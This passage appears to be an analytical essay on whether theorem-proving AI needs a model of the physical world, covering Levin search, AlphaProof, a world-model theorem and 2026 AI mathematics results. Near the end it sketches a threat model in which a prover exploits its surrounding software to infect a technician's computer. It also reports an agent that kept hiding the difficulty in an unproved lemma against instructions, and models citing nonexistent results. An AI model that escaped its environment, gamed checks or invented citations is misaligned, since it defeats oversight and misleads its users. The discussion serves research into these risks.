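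Schoenfeld says that, in general terms, people who are reading, writing or solving mathematical problems all check how well it is going and change course if necessary. But the evidence that learning to do this with proofs carries over to other projects is much weaker. Two early studies he cites found that students who had learned general heuristics did not apply them in new domains.

Pólya's advice to try special cases shows why. Suppose you want a formula for this sum:

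1/2! + 2/3! + 3/4! + … + n/(n+1)!

Schoenfeld counts different ways of trying special cases as different strategies that go by the same name. To find a formula for the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)!, you can try n = 1, 2 and 3. This gives 1/2, 5/6 and 23/24, which suggests the answer 1 − 1/(n+1)!. But if you want to know what happens to the roots of a polynomial when you reverse the order of its coefficients, trying polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3 can waste a lot of time. It is better to try polynomials that are easy to factor, such as (2x + 1)(x + 4)(3x − 2). Schoenfeld thinks one could find a dozen more such strategies, so someone who knows only the name still has to learn which special cases to try.

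Chess provides similar evidence. In a study that Schoenfeld describes, chess masters glanced at positions from real games and reproduced them almost perfectly, while novices did badly. When the experimenter placed the pieces at random, the masters did no better than the novices. Much of their skill consisted of knowing familiar patterns, which didn't help with unrealistic positions. This fits Ngo's view that mathematics is largely pattern recognition. Schoenfeld warns against overstating the role of patterns, though, because chess players and mathematicians also rely on strategy when they work at the limit of their abilities.

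### Could people have done it any other way?

Even if further studies fully vindicated Yudkowsky and showed that people prove theorems entirely with abilities that evolved for handling tools and other people, it wouldn't follow that a machine has to do the same. A commenter on the published transcript of his discussion with Ngo asked whether we could have observed anything else. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so anyone who proves them must be using abilities that evolved for something else.

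Bayes' rule makes the objection precise. Let H be the hypothesis that mathematics needs these older abilities, and let R be the observation that people use them. Then

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The last fraction gives the odds of H before the observation, and the left-hand side gives the odds afterwards. Human mathematicians will use older abilities whether or not H is true, because they have no others. So both probabilities in the middle fraction are close to 1, their ratio is also close to 1, and the observation hardly changes the odds.

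The commenter granted that the human case is some evidence, since it shows that at least one possible kind of mind can both prove theorems and reason about people. But people learn to deal with one another before they learn mathematics, and Yudkowsky was worried about going from mathematics to dealing with people. Human mathematicians are therefore poor evidence about what a machine that starts with mathematics would learn about people.

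A defender of the shared-machinery argument can reply that trained networks also reuse what they have already learned. Another commenter suggested why they would. Suppose a network with 100 switches can solve all its training tasks in two ways. One uses the same machinery for several tasks and needs 20 switches in particular positions. The other 80 can be in any position, so 2⁸⁰ settings of the network implement this solution. The second way uses separate machinery for each task and needs 30 switches in particular positions, so only 2⁷⁰ settings implement it. The first solution has about a thousand times as many settings, so training is more likely to produce it. Real networks have adjustable numbers instead of switches, and the commenter only sketched the idea, but it would explain why training tends to lead to reuse.

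The commenter disputed Ngo's point that a genomic bottleneck limits what people inherit. They argued that much of the human genome is junk, so there seems to be room for more inherited knowledge if it were useful. Someone else replied that junk DNA is little burden because mutations in it do no harm. Useful DNA needs constant selection to keep it intact, which could limit how much knowledge a species passes on. Even if Ngo was wrong about the bottleneck, the switches don't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion. They give a reason for a network to share machinery among its training tasks, and a prover trained only on formal mathematics would share it among theorems.

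A language model, like a human student, already has knowledge of the world that it can reuse when it learns to prove theorems. Evidence from humans is therefore a better guide to language models than to provers trained only on formal mathematics.

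## How far can proof search go without a model of the world?

In principle, proof search can prove any provable theorem without a world model, because listing every possible proof in order of length eventually turns up the right one. The difficulty is how long this takes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) makes the same point about search in general, noting that brute force always succeeds if given time exponential in the length of the solution.

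### Searching through programs

A machine can search for proofs by listing programs that might find them, instead of listing the proofs themselves. The computer scientist Leonid Levin published such a method in 1973. It is optimal up to a constant factor, and he recalls arriving at it through a construction similar to one in Kolmogorov's work on measuring information. The method works for any problem whose solutions a machine can check, including finding formal proofs.

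Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they output. Short programs get more time. A program that is l bits long gets a fraction 2^(−l) of the total, so each extra bit halves its share. Now let p\* be any program that finds a proof of the theorem, let l(p\*) be its length in bits, and let t\* be the time it takes to run plus the time to check its proof. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the time that Levin's search needs:

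2^l(p\*) × t\*

The bound holds because the method gives p\* one part in 2^l(p\*) of the total time. The whole search therefore has to run for 2^l(p\*) times as long as p\* needs before p\* finishes.

The factor 2^l(p\*) doesn't depend on the theorem. If someone writes a brilliant prover next year, Levin's search will already match its speed on every theorem, up to this factor. But a prover only 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, gives a factor of about 10^301. The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* calls the constant "ridiculously large" in most cases.

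Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, reduced the factor to 5 but added a large constant to the running time. His method searches by brute force for a proof that some fast program always gives the right answers. The constant roughly doubles with every extra bit in that proof, so the exponential growth has moved from the factor to the constant.

Levin's search works "without a world model" only in the sense that the programmer doesn't supply one. The search runs every program, including any that contain a world model, so if the fastest short prover worked by simulating physics, the search would run it too. The bound does not specify what the successful program contains.

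### How much a good guide saves

Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, with 20 possible steps at each point and only one of them right. There are 20^50 possible sequences, or about 10^65. A computer that tried a billion sequences per second would need more than 10^48 years to try them all.

Now suppose a guide gives the right step a probability q at each point. The program picks steps at random with these probabilities and starts again whenever an attempt fails. The chance that all 50 steps are right is q^50, so the program needs 1/q^50 attempts on average. That is about 10^15 attempts if q is 0.5, which would take our computer 13 days, but only about 200 attempts if q is 0.9.

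A real search can go back to the last good position instead of starting again, but that helps only if the program can tell which positions are good. Lean immediately rejects a step that breaks the rules, but it accepts a legal step that leads nowhere. If a program could recognise every wrong step right after taking it, it would need at most 20 tries at each of 50 points, or 1,000 in total, even if it tried the steps in random order. So a guide can help by suggesting steps, judging positions, or both.

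Working forwards from known truths without a guide is even worse. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, imagine starting with k true statements, joining every pair with "and", and repeating the process on the results. Ignoring small factors, the number of new statements grows as k², k⁴, k⁸. Ten statements become about 10^32 after five rounds, all of them true but uninteresting.

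Ngo and Yudkowsky's dispute about theorem proving is therefore largely about what information a good guide has to contain. A guide that raises q from 0.05 to 0.9 contains a lot of information, but it reduces the search by the same amount whether that information is only about proofs or also about tools and people.

### Guides that people wrote by hand

Some early successes used guides that consisted of a few rules of thumb. In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If we write + for "or" and n for "not", two of the equations say that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

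n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

It's easy to check that this holds when x and y are true or false. It's much harder to derive all the other laws of Boolean algebra from the three equations, and good mathematicians, including Alfred Tarski, tried and failed. In 1996, EQP, a program William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after searching for about eight days. EQP made new equations by substituting equals for equals, simplified them, gave priority to short ones and threw away any that were too long. It had some human help from Steve Winker, who had already shown that proving a simpler condition would be enough.

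In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a different kind of search to solve the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. You can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once you include 7,825.

There are 2^7825 ways to colour those numbers, so no computer could try them all. The solver chose colours for a few numbers and worked out what followed. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue, because 3² + 4² = 5². If 12 is also blue, 13 has to be red. Once the solver reached a contradiction, it could rule out every colouring that included those choices. The researchers used rules of thumb to split the problem into about a million cases, and a supercomputer solved them in about two days. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

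We can explain the success of both programs without assuming that either had a model of the physical world. EQP stored equations and rules for ranking them. The solver stored colours, constraints and rules for choosing which number to colour next. Each could apply the rules of its proof environment exactly because programmers had built them in. EQP contained no information about what people might use logic for, or even that the plus sign stood for "or".

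These results support Ngo's view that a machine can beat people at a hard mathematical task without any other knowledge. But both problems suited the methods unusually well, because one involved fairly short equations and the other a finite number of cases. Limiting the length of equations does little to help find a proof that needs a new definition. People also had to notice that the problems were suitable, put them into the right form and tune the search, so part of the guidance came from people, who have models of the world.

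### How AlphaProof finds a proof

DeepMind's AlphaProof learns much of its guidance from its own successful proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes theorem proving as a game played in Lean. A position consists of the facts available so far and the remaining goals. A move is a tactic, a Lean command that carries out a proof step. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better.

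AlphaProof's neural network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the position as text and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. If a tactic splits a goal into two parts, the estimate counts only the longer one. For example, if the parts need 3 and 10 more steps, the estimate should be 10, not 13. A split into parts of 6 and 7 steps would score better, so this estimate favors dividing problems evenly.

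A search program uses both outputs to build a tree of positions. It repeatedly follows a path through the tree, tries new tactics at the end of it, and runs the network on the positions that result. Slightly simplified, it chooses the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is higher when the rest of the proof looks shorter, and P is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. N counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this position, n counts how often it has tried this one, and c controls how much it explores.

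Suppose c is 1, and Q is 0.9 raised to one less than the estimated number of steps in the proof. Tactic A has a P of 0.6, the search has tried it 8 times, and its proof is an estimated 10 steps long. Tactic B has a P of 0.1, the search has tried it once, and its proof is an estimated 5 steps long. A scores 0.39 + 0.20 = 0.59, and B scores 0.66 + 0.15 = 0.81. The search tries B next, although the network gave it a much lower probability.

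When a goal has split into several parts, the search concentrates on the part that looks hardest, because there's little point in finishing the easy parts if the hard one is impossible. AlphaProof also keeps the whole search tree and can return to any position in it, so it never has to commit to a step. Whether or not such a search counts as agency, a wrong step in it does much less harm than a wrong decision in running a company, where a manager can't go back and choose differently.

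### How AlphaProof gets better

The researchers first trained the network to predict missing text in about 300 billion tokens of writing and code. They then trained it on about 300,000 examples of tactics from human proofs in Mathlib, so at this stage it was mostly imitating people.

For the main stage of training, the researchers needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean. They used a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but they were still usable because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them.

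AlphaProof then worked on these problems, and Lean checked its results. Training used the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, but not failed attempts. A scheduling program gave priority to new problems and to those AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It also allowed more search on a problem after recent failures.

By the end of this training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, with only 300 rounds of search per problem. Earlier versions couldn't solve that many even with vastly more search. As in the 50-step example, a better guide greatly reduced the number of attempts needed.

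For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the problem until it can prove the original or runs out of time. Gemini and some simpler programs generate hundreds of thousands of these variants, such as easier versions, more general versions and possible lemmas. Hubert and colleagues say they took the idea from Pólya, who advised people to solve a related problem first.

AlphaProof solved 33.2% of 258 past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Twelve hours of search raised this to 43.7%. Training on variants of each problem, which took 500 chip-days per problem, raised it to 58.3%.

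### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tried the system on that year's six Olympiad problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Several of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof ruled out many of the wrong ones by disproving them. Spending at most ten minutes on each candidate, it eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem but only 7% of those to the sixth.

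AlphaProof proved three of the five, after training for two or three days on variants of each. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants had solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two programs scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold, though they took much longer than the contestants were allowed.

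Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. One was about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters. AlphaProof also did worse in combinatorics on past Olympiads. Even with variants, it solved 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory.

AlphaProof probably had worse practice material in combinatorics, because combinatorics problems are hard to translate into Lean. Experts failed to translate the snail problem on the first day. On a sample of Olympiad problems, the automatic translator got 81.3% of the algebra problems right and only 33.3% of the combinatorics problems. This could explain the results even if mathematics doesn't draw on knowledge of the physical world. People can picture the snail, and perhaps picturing it helps, but the results don't show how much a model of snails and boards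 would have helped AlphaProof.

### What AlphaProof has no data about

The parts of AlphaProof represent different things, and most of them deal only with proofs.

| Part | What it represents | What it has no data about |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | The exact effect of each tactic | Which legal tactics are worth trying |
| Suggested tactics | Which tactics tend to work in similar positions | Who wants the proof, or why |
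| Estimate of difficulty | The number of steps left on the longest branch | What will happen once the proof is finished |
| Search tree | The positions reached and how often the search has visited them | Anything outside this attempt at a proof |
| Scheduling program | Past results on each problem, and how much search to allow | What the problems are about |

AlphaProof has a partial model of the proof environment. It can estimate how far a position is from a finished proof, but it doesn't have to predict the immediate effect of a tactic, because it can run the tactic in Lean. Some theorists argue that success at tasks with many steps implies a world model, but for AlphaProof that world would be the space of partial proofs.

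It's less clear what the network has learned about the physical world. Hubert and colleagues describe its first training data as code and mathematical text, but they also mention a "broad web corpus". Even mathematical text includes many word problems about trains, ladders and bags of marbles. The network may have learned something about these objects from them, although its only input during a search is the current position in Lean. The system also relied on Gemini, which was trained on a much wider range of human writing, to translate the practice problems, generate many of the variants and guess the Olympiad answers.

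AlphaProof shows that a search can work well when its guide receives only proof states. But researchers may have needed human text about other things to produce such a good guide, so AlphaProof isn't a clean test of Ngo's argument.

### Formal proof search in 2026

Other provers soon surpassed AlphaProof's Olympiad result. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a system called Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad. Two others, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

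The agent that settled nine open Erdős problems in 2026 combined AlphaProof with a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini wrote proof outlines in Lean and could use AlphaProof to fill the gaps. A cheaper language model compared the outlines and rated them, much as chess federations rate players, and the search built on the higher-rated ones. The ratings were necessary because Lean can show whether a proof is complete, but not which of two unfinished proofs is more promising.

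For one of the nine problems, the agent needed knowledge about numbers but none about the physical world. One set contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9. Another contains the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, such as 0, 1, 4, 5 and 16. The problem is whether the sums of a number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large. The agent proved that they don't, using the fact that powers of 3 sometimes come close to powers of 4, as 243 and 256 do.

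The agent did lack information about what people meant. Its first proof for this problem used the wrong kind of density because the original wording was ambiguous. After the researchers corrected the formal statement, the agent proved that too.

The researchers then removed parts of the agent to see which mattered. In the simplest version, Gemini just wrote Lean, read the error messages and tried again, with notes on lessons from earlier attempts. Chaudhuri reports that this version also solved all nine problems. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of them but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof's tree search solved none on its own. The simple version also solved none when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller language models.

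AlphaProof failed on problems that a general language model could solve with a checker and a simple loop, but this is weak evidence against the idea of a narrow prover. The test used a weaker setup than the Olympiad, where AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem. All nine problems were ones that a Gemini-based agent had already solved. Gemini also differs from AlphaProof in many ways besides its knowledge of the world. It can write an informal plan, propose a whole chain of lemmas and learn from its mistakes during an attempt. To find out whether knowledge of the world matters, researchers would have to compare two provers with similar designs and computing resources but different training data.

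In a sample of unsolved problems, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that nearly restated the theorem. It kept doing this even when the researchers told it not to. It also sometimes relied on "known results" that didn't exist. Lean caught these failures because the proofs still had gaps. They look like failures of mathematical guidance, and it's hard to see how knowing more about the world outside mathematics would have prevented them.

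### When nobody supplies the rules

All these provers start with a precise statement and a complete set of rules. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with neither. It plays unfamiliar video games, works out the rules by trying things, and writes them as short programs. If a rule conflicts with an observation, the system must revise or drop the rule before continuing. It then translates the rules into Lean and proves theorems about the game.

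The researchers tested the system on two levels they had made impossible to win by setting the number of points a player could spend just below the minimum needed. In all six runs, the system proved that no sequence of moves could win under the rules it had learned. Lean accepted every proof, but in two runs some of the learned rules were wrong, so the system had overestimated the minimum. The researchers told it only that a win was possible with fewer points. It then corrected its rules and proved the right minimum.

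This system needs a model of its environment because it has to learn what its actions do. AlphaProof can get that information from Lean, exactly and as often as needed.

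## Does success over many steps imply a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks with many steps must contain a model of its environment. If the theorem applies to provers, a superhuman prover must also contain a model of its environment.

### What the theorem claims

In the theorem, an environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

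The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of simple ones, or choices between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. "Go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger" has depth 3, however many moves it takes a robot to reach the kitchen.

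The failure rate, δ, measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 achieves it at least 40% of the time.

Now let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, and prove that for any n greater than 1,

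|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

### How choices reveal a model

Suppose a robot can push a door that opens on 70% of pushes and then closes again. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open more than k times. The buttons only show which option the robot has chosen.

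If k is 3, the robot should press blue, because the door will almost certainly open more than three times. If k is 8, it should press red. The chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect robot switches from blue to red when k reaches 7. Someone who has never seen the door can infer from this that it opens about 70% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6 or wait until 8, so its choices are less informative.

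Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the ten pushes, their ten results and the button press each count as a simple goal. With P = 0.7, n = 21 and δ = 0.5, the bound is √[0.42 / (20 × 0.5)], or about 0.20. With a thousand pushes, n is 2,001 and the bound falls to 0.02. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove, however, that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be perfect at every goal it has to reach with its next action and still reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. Any choices it makes are consistent with an environment in which all actions work equally well, where the chance of success could be 1% or 99%.

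The researchers also tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth up to 100, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.156 to 0.032 when they increased the agents' training data from 500 steps to 10,000. This is encouraging, because all the agents failed completely at some goals and the theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but isn't evidence that other kinds of agents have one.

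The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, as long as their failure rate is below one half. This limit makes sense because a robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would pick the better option half the time without knowing anything about the door. The paper also extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly see, and shows that the theorem needs a much smaller range of goals than the full set of depth n.

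### Applying the theorem to proofs

For a prover, the states are partial proofs and the actions are proof steps. The theorem can't show that a prover has a model of a room, a computer or a person, because none of the states describes one.

Proof steps are also more predictable than the door. A given step in a given position always has the same result, so P is either 0 or 1, the bound is zero, and the estimate is exact. Imagine giving a prover this choice:

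- Start with step A, later use induction in a certain position, and get a certain pair of new goals.
- Start with step B, later use induction in the same position, and get anything else.

One of these is impossible. A deterministic prover with any chance of success must pick the other, so we can tell from its choice what induction does there.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit proof search well. The rules of Lean don't change during a proof, and Lean displays the current position. The theorem also assumes a finite number of positions, but there are infinitely many partial proofs because formulas can be any length. This mismatch matters little, because every real computer limits the length of formulas, which makes the number finite.

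A bigger problem is that some proof steps are irreversible. To prove "p or q", a prover may commit to proving p. If p is false and q is true, its goal is now impossible and no further step leads back. The theorem needs a way back because the robot has to return to the door after each push. We can fix this by adding an action that restarts the proof, or by letting the prover return to earlier positions, as AlphaProof does. Because proof steps are deterministic, the prover can learn what a step does from one attempt, so it only has to reach each position once.

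The assumption about goals fails more seriously. Provers like AlphaProof have one goal, which is to finish the proof (or to disprove the statement). "Eventually reach a position with nothing left to prove" has depth 1, whether the proof takes five steps or five million. A new statement changes the starting position but not the kind of goal. The error bound applies only to depths greater than 1, and the result about looking one step ahead applies only to goals that the next action has to achieve, so neither covers a prover that just finishes proofs. Under this theorem, then, success over many steps isn't enough to imply a world model; the agent also has to succeed at a range of goals with several parts.

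The theorem would apply to a prover that could follow detailed instructions, such as "reach this position, split the goal in two, then finish the left half first". A language model that writes a plan for a proof and carries it out comes closer to this than AlphaProof does.

An agent with a single goal may still reveal something about its environment. The blog post *How much information does an optimal policy contain* considers an agent that maximizes a reward based on the states it visits. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5^20 ways to assign an action to every state. If all environments were equally likely beforehand, learning which assignment is best provides 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46, bits of information about the environment. This is only partial information, because the transition probabilities are real numbers and specifying them would take infinitely many bits.

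We can't apply this figure directly to proofs, though. The result holds for almost all environments, but the exceptions include many in which two actions have exactly the same outcome. This is common in Lean, where several tactics can finish the same goal. If three tactics would work, we learn less about the other two from seeing a prover choose one.

The world model may also be outside the neural network. A prover could follow detailed instructions by trying every tactic in Lean, looking at the results, and going back if they are wrong. It could succeed without having learned to predict anything, because Lean already contains the rules. The theorem is true of the prover and Lean together, so it doesn't show that the neural network contains a model. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that an agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

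If a prover has an accurate model of proof steps, it could use that model for goals that never came up in training, such as finding the shortest proof or avoiding a certain axiom. Richens and colleagues suggest that this is how unexpected abilities might emerge from simple training tasks. This supports Yudkowsky's view that abilities come in bundles, but only for abilities within the same environment, so it doesn't extend from proving theorems to talking a guard into opening a door.

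### A system that writes down its world model

Richens and colleagues extract a hidden model from an agent's choices. Pan and colleagues built a game-playing system that writes its model down, so their experiments show what a learned model can contribute to a proof and how it can go wrong.

In one game, the player clicks buttons to move coloured tiles into matching slots. The system first described the buttons with eleven rules, then found that every button just rearranges the tiles and replaced the rules with one. Under that rule, no button can change the number of yellow tiles. When the researchers recoloured the only yellow tile, the system could therefore prove that no sequence of clicks would fill the yellow slot, without searching through the sequences. With the single rule, proofs that a level was impossible needed only a third to a half as many intermediate results.

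The researchers ran the system with Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's language models, on all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must discover the rules for themselves. It completed all 183 levels and scored 99.9 out of 100. Its winning runs took 7,448 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline, but it used 24,604 actions including exploration and failed attempts. Opus 5 scored only 40.7 in the official set-up, which doesn't let it run code. Three other systems that could run code scored between 99 and 100, so the high score isn't much evidence for this way of building models.

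Other tests are better evidence that the system had learned the rules. The researchers froze its rules for the tile game and tried them on two rearranged levels. The rules correctly predicted the next layout in all 4,160 cases. In another game, the researchers changed what a click does. The old rules conflicted with all 4,031 moves in the altered game, as they should have.

Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with ordinary coding tools, were also tested on the two levels that the researchers had made impossible to win. In twelve runs, neither model produced a Lean proof, and only one run found the correct minimum cost of winning. Pan and colleagues' system, using Opus 5.5, had found it in four of six runs. One of its two mistakes was missing that a block collects any fuel it grows over, which made the cheapest win appear to cost 20 points instead of 19.

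A correct answer didn't guarantee a correct model, either. The researchers compared the six final proofs with the game's code. Five also ruled out a win in the real game, after the researchers had extended some of the proofs to cover moves missing from the learned rules. The sixth did not, although its run had reported the right minimum cost. Its rules let the block collect fuel where the game doesn't and missed a refund elsewhere.

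Opus 5.5 found such mistakes more often when it knew which rules a proof relied on. In another experiment, the researchers put a false rule into a model of one of the levels and asked Opus 5.5 to find a move that showed the rule was false. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, in 29 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used, and in 30 when the researchers told it which rule was false.

### Could a prover deduce the physical world?

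The theorem of Richens and colleagues puts only a lower limit on what a capable agent's choices encode, so a prover might also have a model of the physical world that it doesn't need. Training on human writing is an obvious way to acquire one. Some people worry that even a prover without such training could deduce facts about the world from its code or inputs, as Bob suggested in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

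Others reply that pure mathematics contains too little information to reveal what the physical world is like. The axioms of arithmetic don't even imply that a physical world exists. A prover can work out how planets would move if gravity weakened with the square of the distance or with the cube, but it can't determine from those results which kind of gravity we have. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the theorems are equally true either way. Developers could also train the prover only through self-play, without any human data.

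This reply is convincing about mathematical truths, but less so about the files in which people write them down, because people choose which theorems to prove based on their interests. A library with a lot of three-dimensional geometry and base-ten numbers contains some hints about the people who wrote it, and its comments and variable names may contain many more. Still, knowing that these people favor base ten is very far from knowing how to manipulate one of them.

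Computer code contains more information about the world than mathematics does, because it refers to memory, operating systems and networks. Someone who thinks a prover trained only on mathematics would be safe might still want developers to remove revealing names from programs before adding them to its training data. A prover that could read its own code would also learn something about its hardware.

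The strongest objection is that a prover might not need to know much about people to cause trouble. Human hackers regularly break into computer systems, and a prover with access to the software around it might find a weakness without knowing what its developers look like or want. It could then, for example, infect the computer of someone who logs in to fix it. But this prover can do more than submit proof steps, because its environment includes that software. Training it only on mathematics is then much less reassuring.

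It may also be hard to keep the data pure if the prover is to be useful. Mathematicians usually want to understand a proof as well as know that one exists, and a prover that explains its proofs in English has to be trained on English text.

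## What kinds of system reached superhuman mathematics?

By the end of November 2026, AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis, announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and settled hundreds of less famous questions. Almost all of these results came from general language models, which people also use to write emails and computer programs. This record is direct evidence about what superhuman mathematics involves under the methods companies use today, but weaker evidence about what mathematics requires.

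| Result in 2026 | System | What people did | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture (May) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Tested the model on open problems | Later papers build on the result |
| Ten results (August) | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | Chose problems, helped write the papers | Lean code by the model |
| Two thirds of the zeta zeros (August) | Unreleased Claude model, about 60 copies | Set the task and gave encouragement | Four mathematicians, and Lean |
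| Navier–Stokes (September) | Unreleased OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents | Chose the problem; the rest is in dispute | Lean code from OpenAI |
| 372 problems (October) | The same OpenAI model | Chose about 4,000 problems | Lean code for 127 |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Claude, version not stated | A leading mathematician steered | Lean community, several checkers |

### From contests to research

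In 2024, people had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which fell just short of gold. General models reached gold a year later. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes its July 2025 entrant as a "general-purpose reasoning model" and reports a score of 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a general model that explores several ideas in parallel, solved five of the six problems perfectly.

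Specialized provers did about as well in contests. Aristotle reached gold-medal standard on the same Olympiad, and AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 Putnam problems during the December competition, according to Lean's news page. It is hard to tell from contests alone which kind of system was better.

An Olympiad solution takes a few pages and uses school mathematics, while a research paper may run to dozens of pages and rely on results from a large literature. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, which DeepMind built by adapting Deep Think to research. Aletheia has three parts that call the same underlying model. One writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, another checks it for mistakes, and the third revises it. The process repeats until the checker approves a solution or the attempts run out.

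This division helps because the model can find mistakes in a finished solution that it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. But unlike Lean, the checking part can be wrong. Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and just over 82% of those solutions were correct.

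Aletheia also searches the web. Without search, the model often cited papers that didn't exist. Internet access alone didn't solve this, but extensive training in using it greatly reduced the number of invented papers. The remaining mistakes were subtler, such as citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain. Letting the model run Python code made little difference. So the model mainly lacked reliable information about what other mathematicians had proved.

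Aletheia's best result, found without human help, was a general formula for some constants in arithmetic geometry. It used methods from a field that the mathematicians who posed the problem didn't know well. Aletheia also tried 700 problems from a database of Erdős's questions and solved four open ones on its own. Most of the supposedly open problems it solved were quite elementary, and one was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese Olympiad team. People wrote the final papers, and Feng and colleagues don't claim that any of the autonomous results is a major advance.

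That same month, OpenAI tried a model that was still in training on First Proof, ten problems that mathematicians had solved during their research. OpenAI thinks that at least five of the model's proofs are probably right. It had also believed another proof was right until outside mathematicians convinced it otherwise. Staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after experts had commented, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI estimated that a university department with the right specialists could solve many of the problems in a week. So in February 2026, general models could do some research mathematics, but they were not yet superhuman.

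A "general" model can still be trained for this kind of work, as the First Proof model was. One of the researchers said a primary focus of its training was to make its thinking more rigorous, so that it could reason for many hours and still be confident in its conclusions.

### The first famous problems

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points with unit spacing has n − 1 such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements that do slightly better, and he conjectured that none does much better. According to Understanding AI, the disproof marked the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. OpenAI's researchers came across it while evaluating the model, and mathematicians have used it in their own work. One follow-up paper disproves another well-known conjecture,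 about sums and products of real numbers.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results from an early version of Astra. One result settles how large a convex shape can be, in any number of dimensions, if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Another disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, that certain algebraic structures determine the groups they come from. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public price of an existing OpenAI model.

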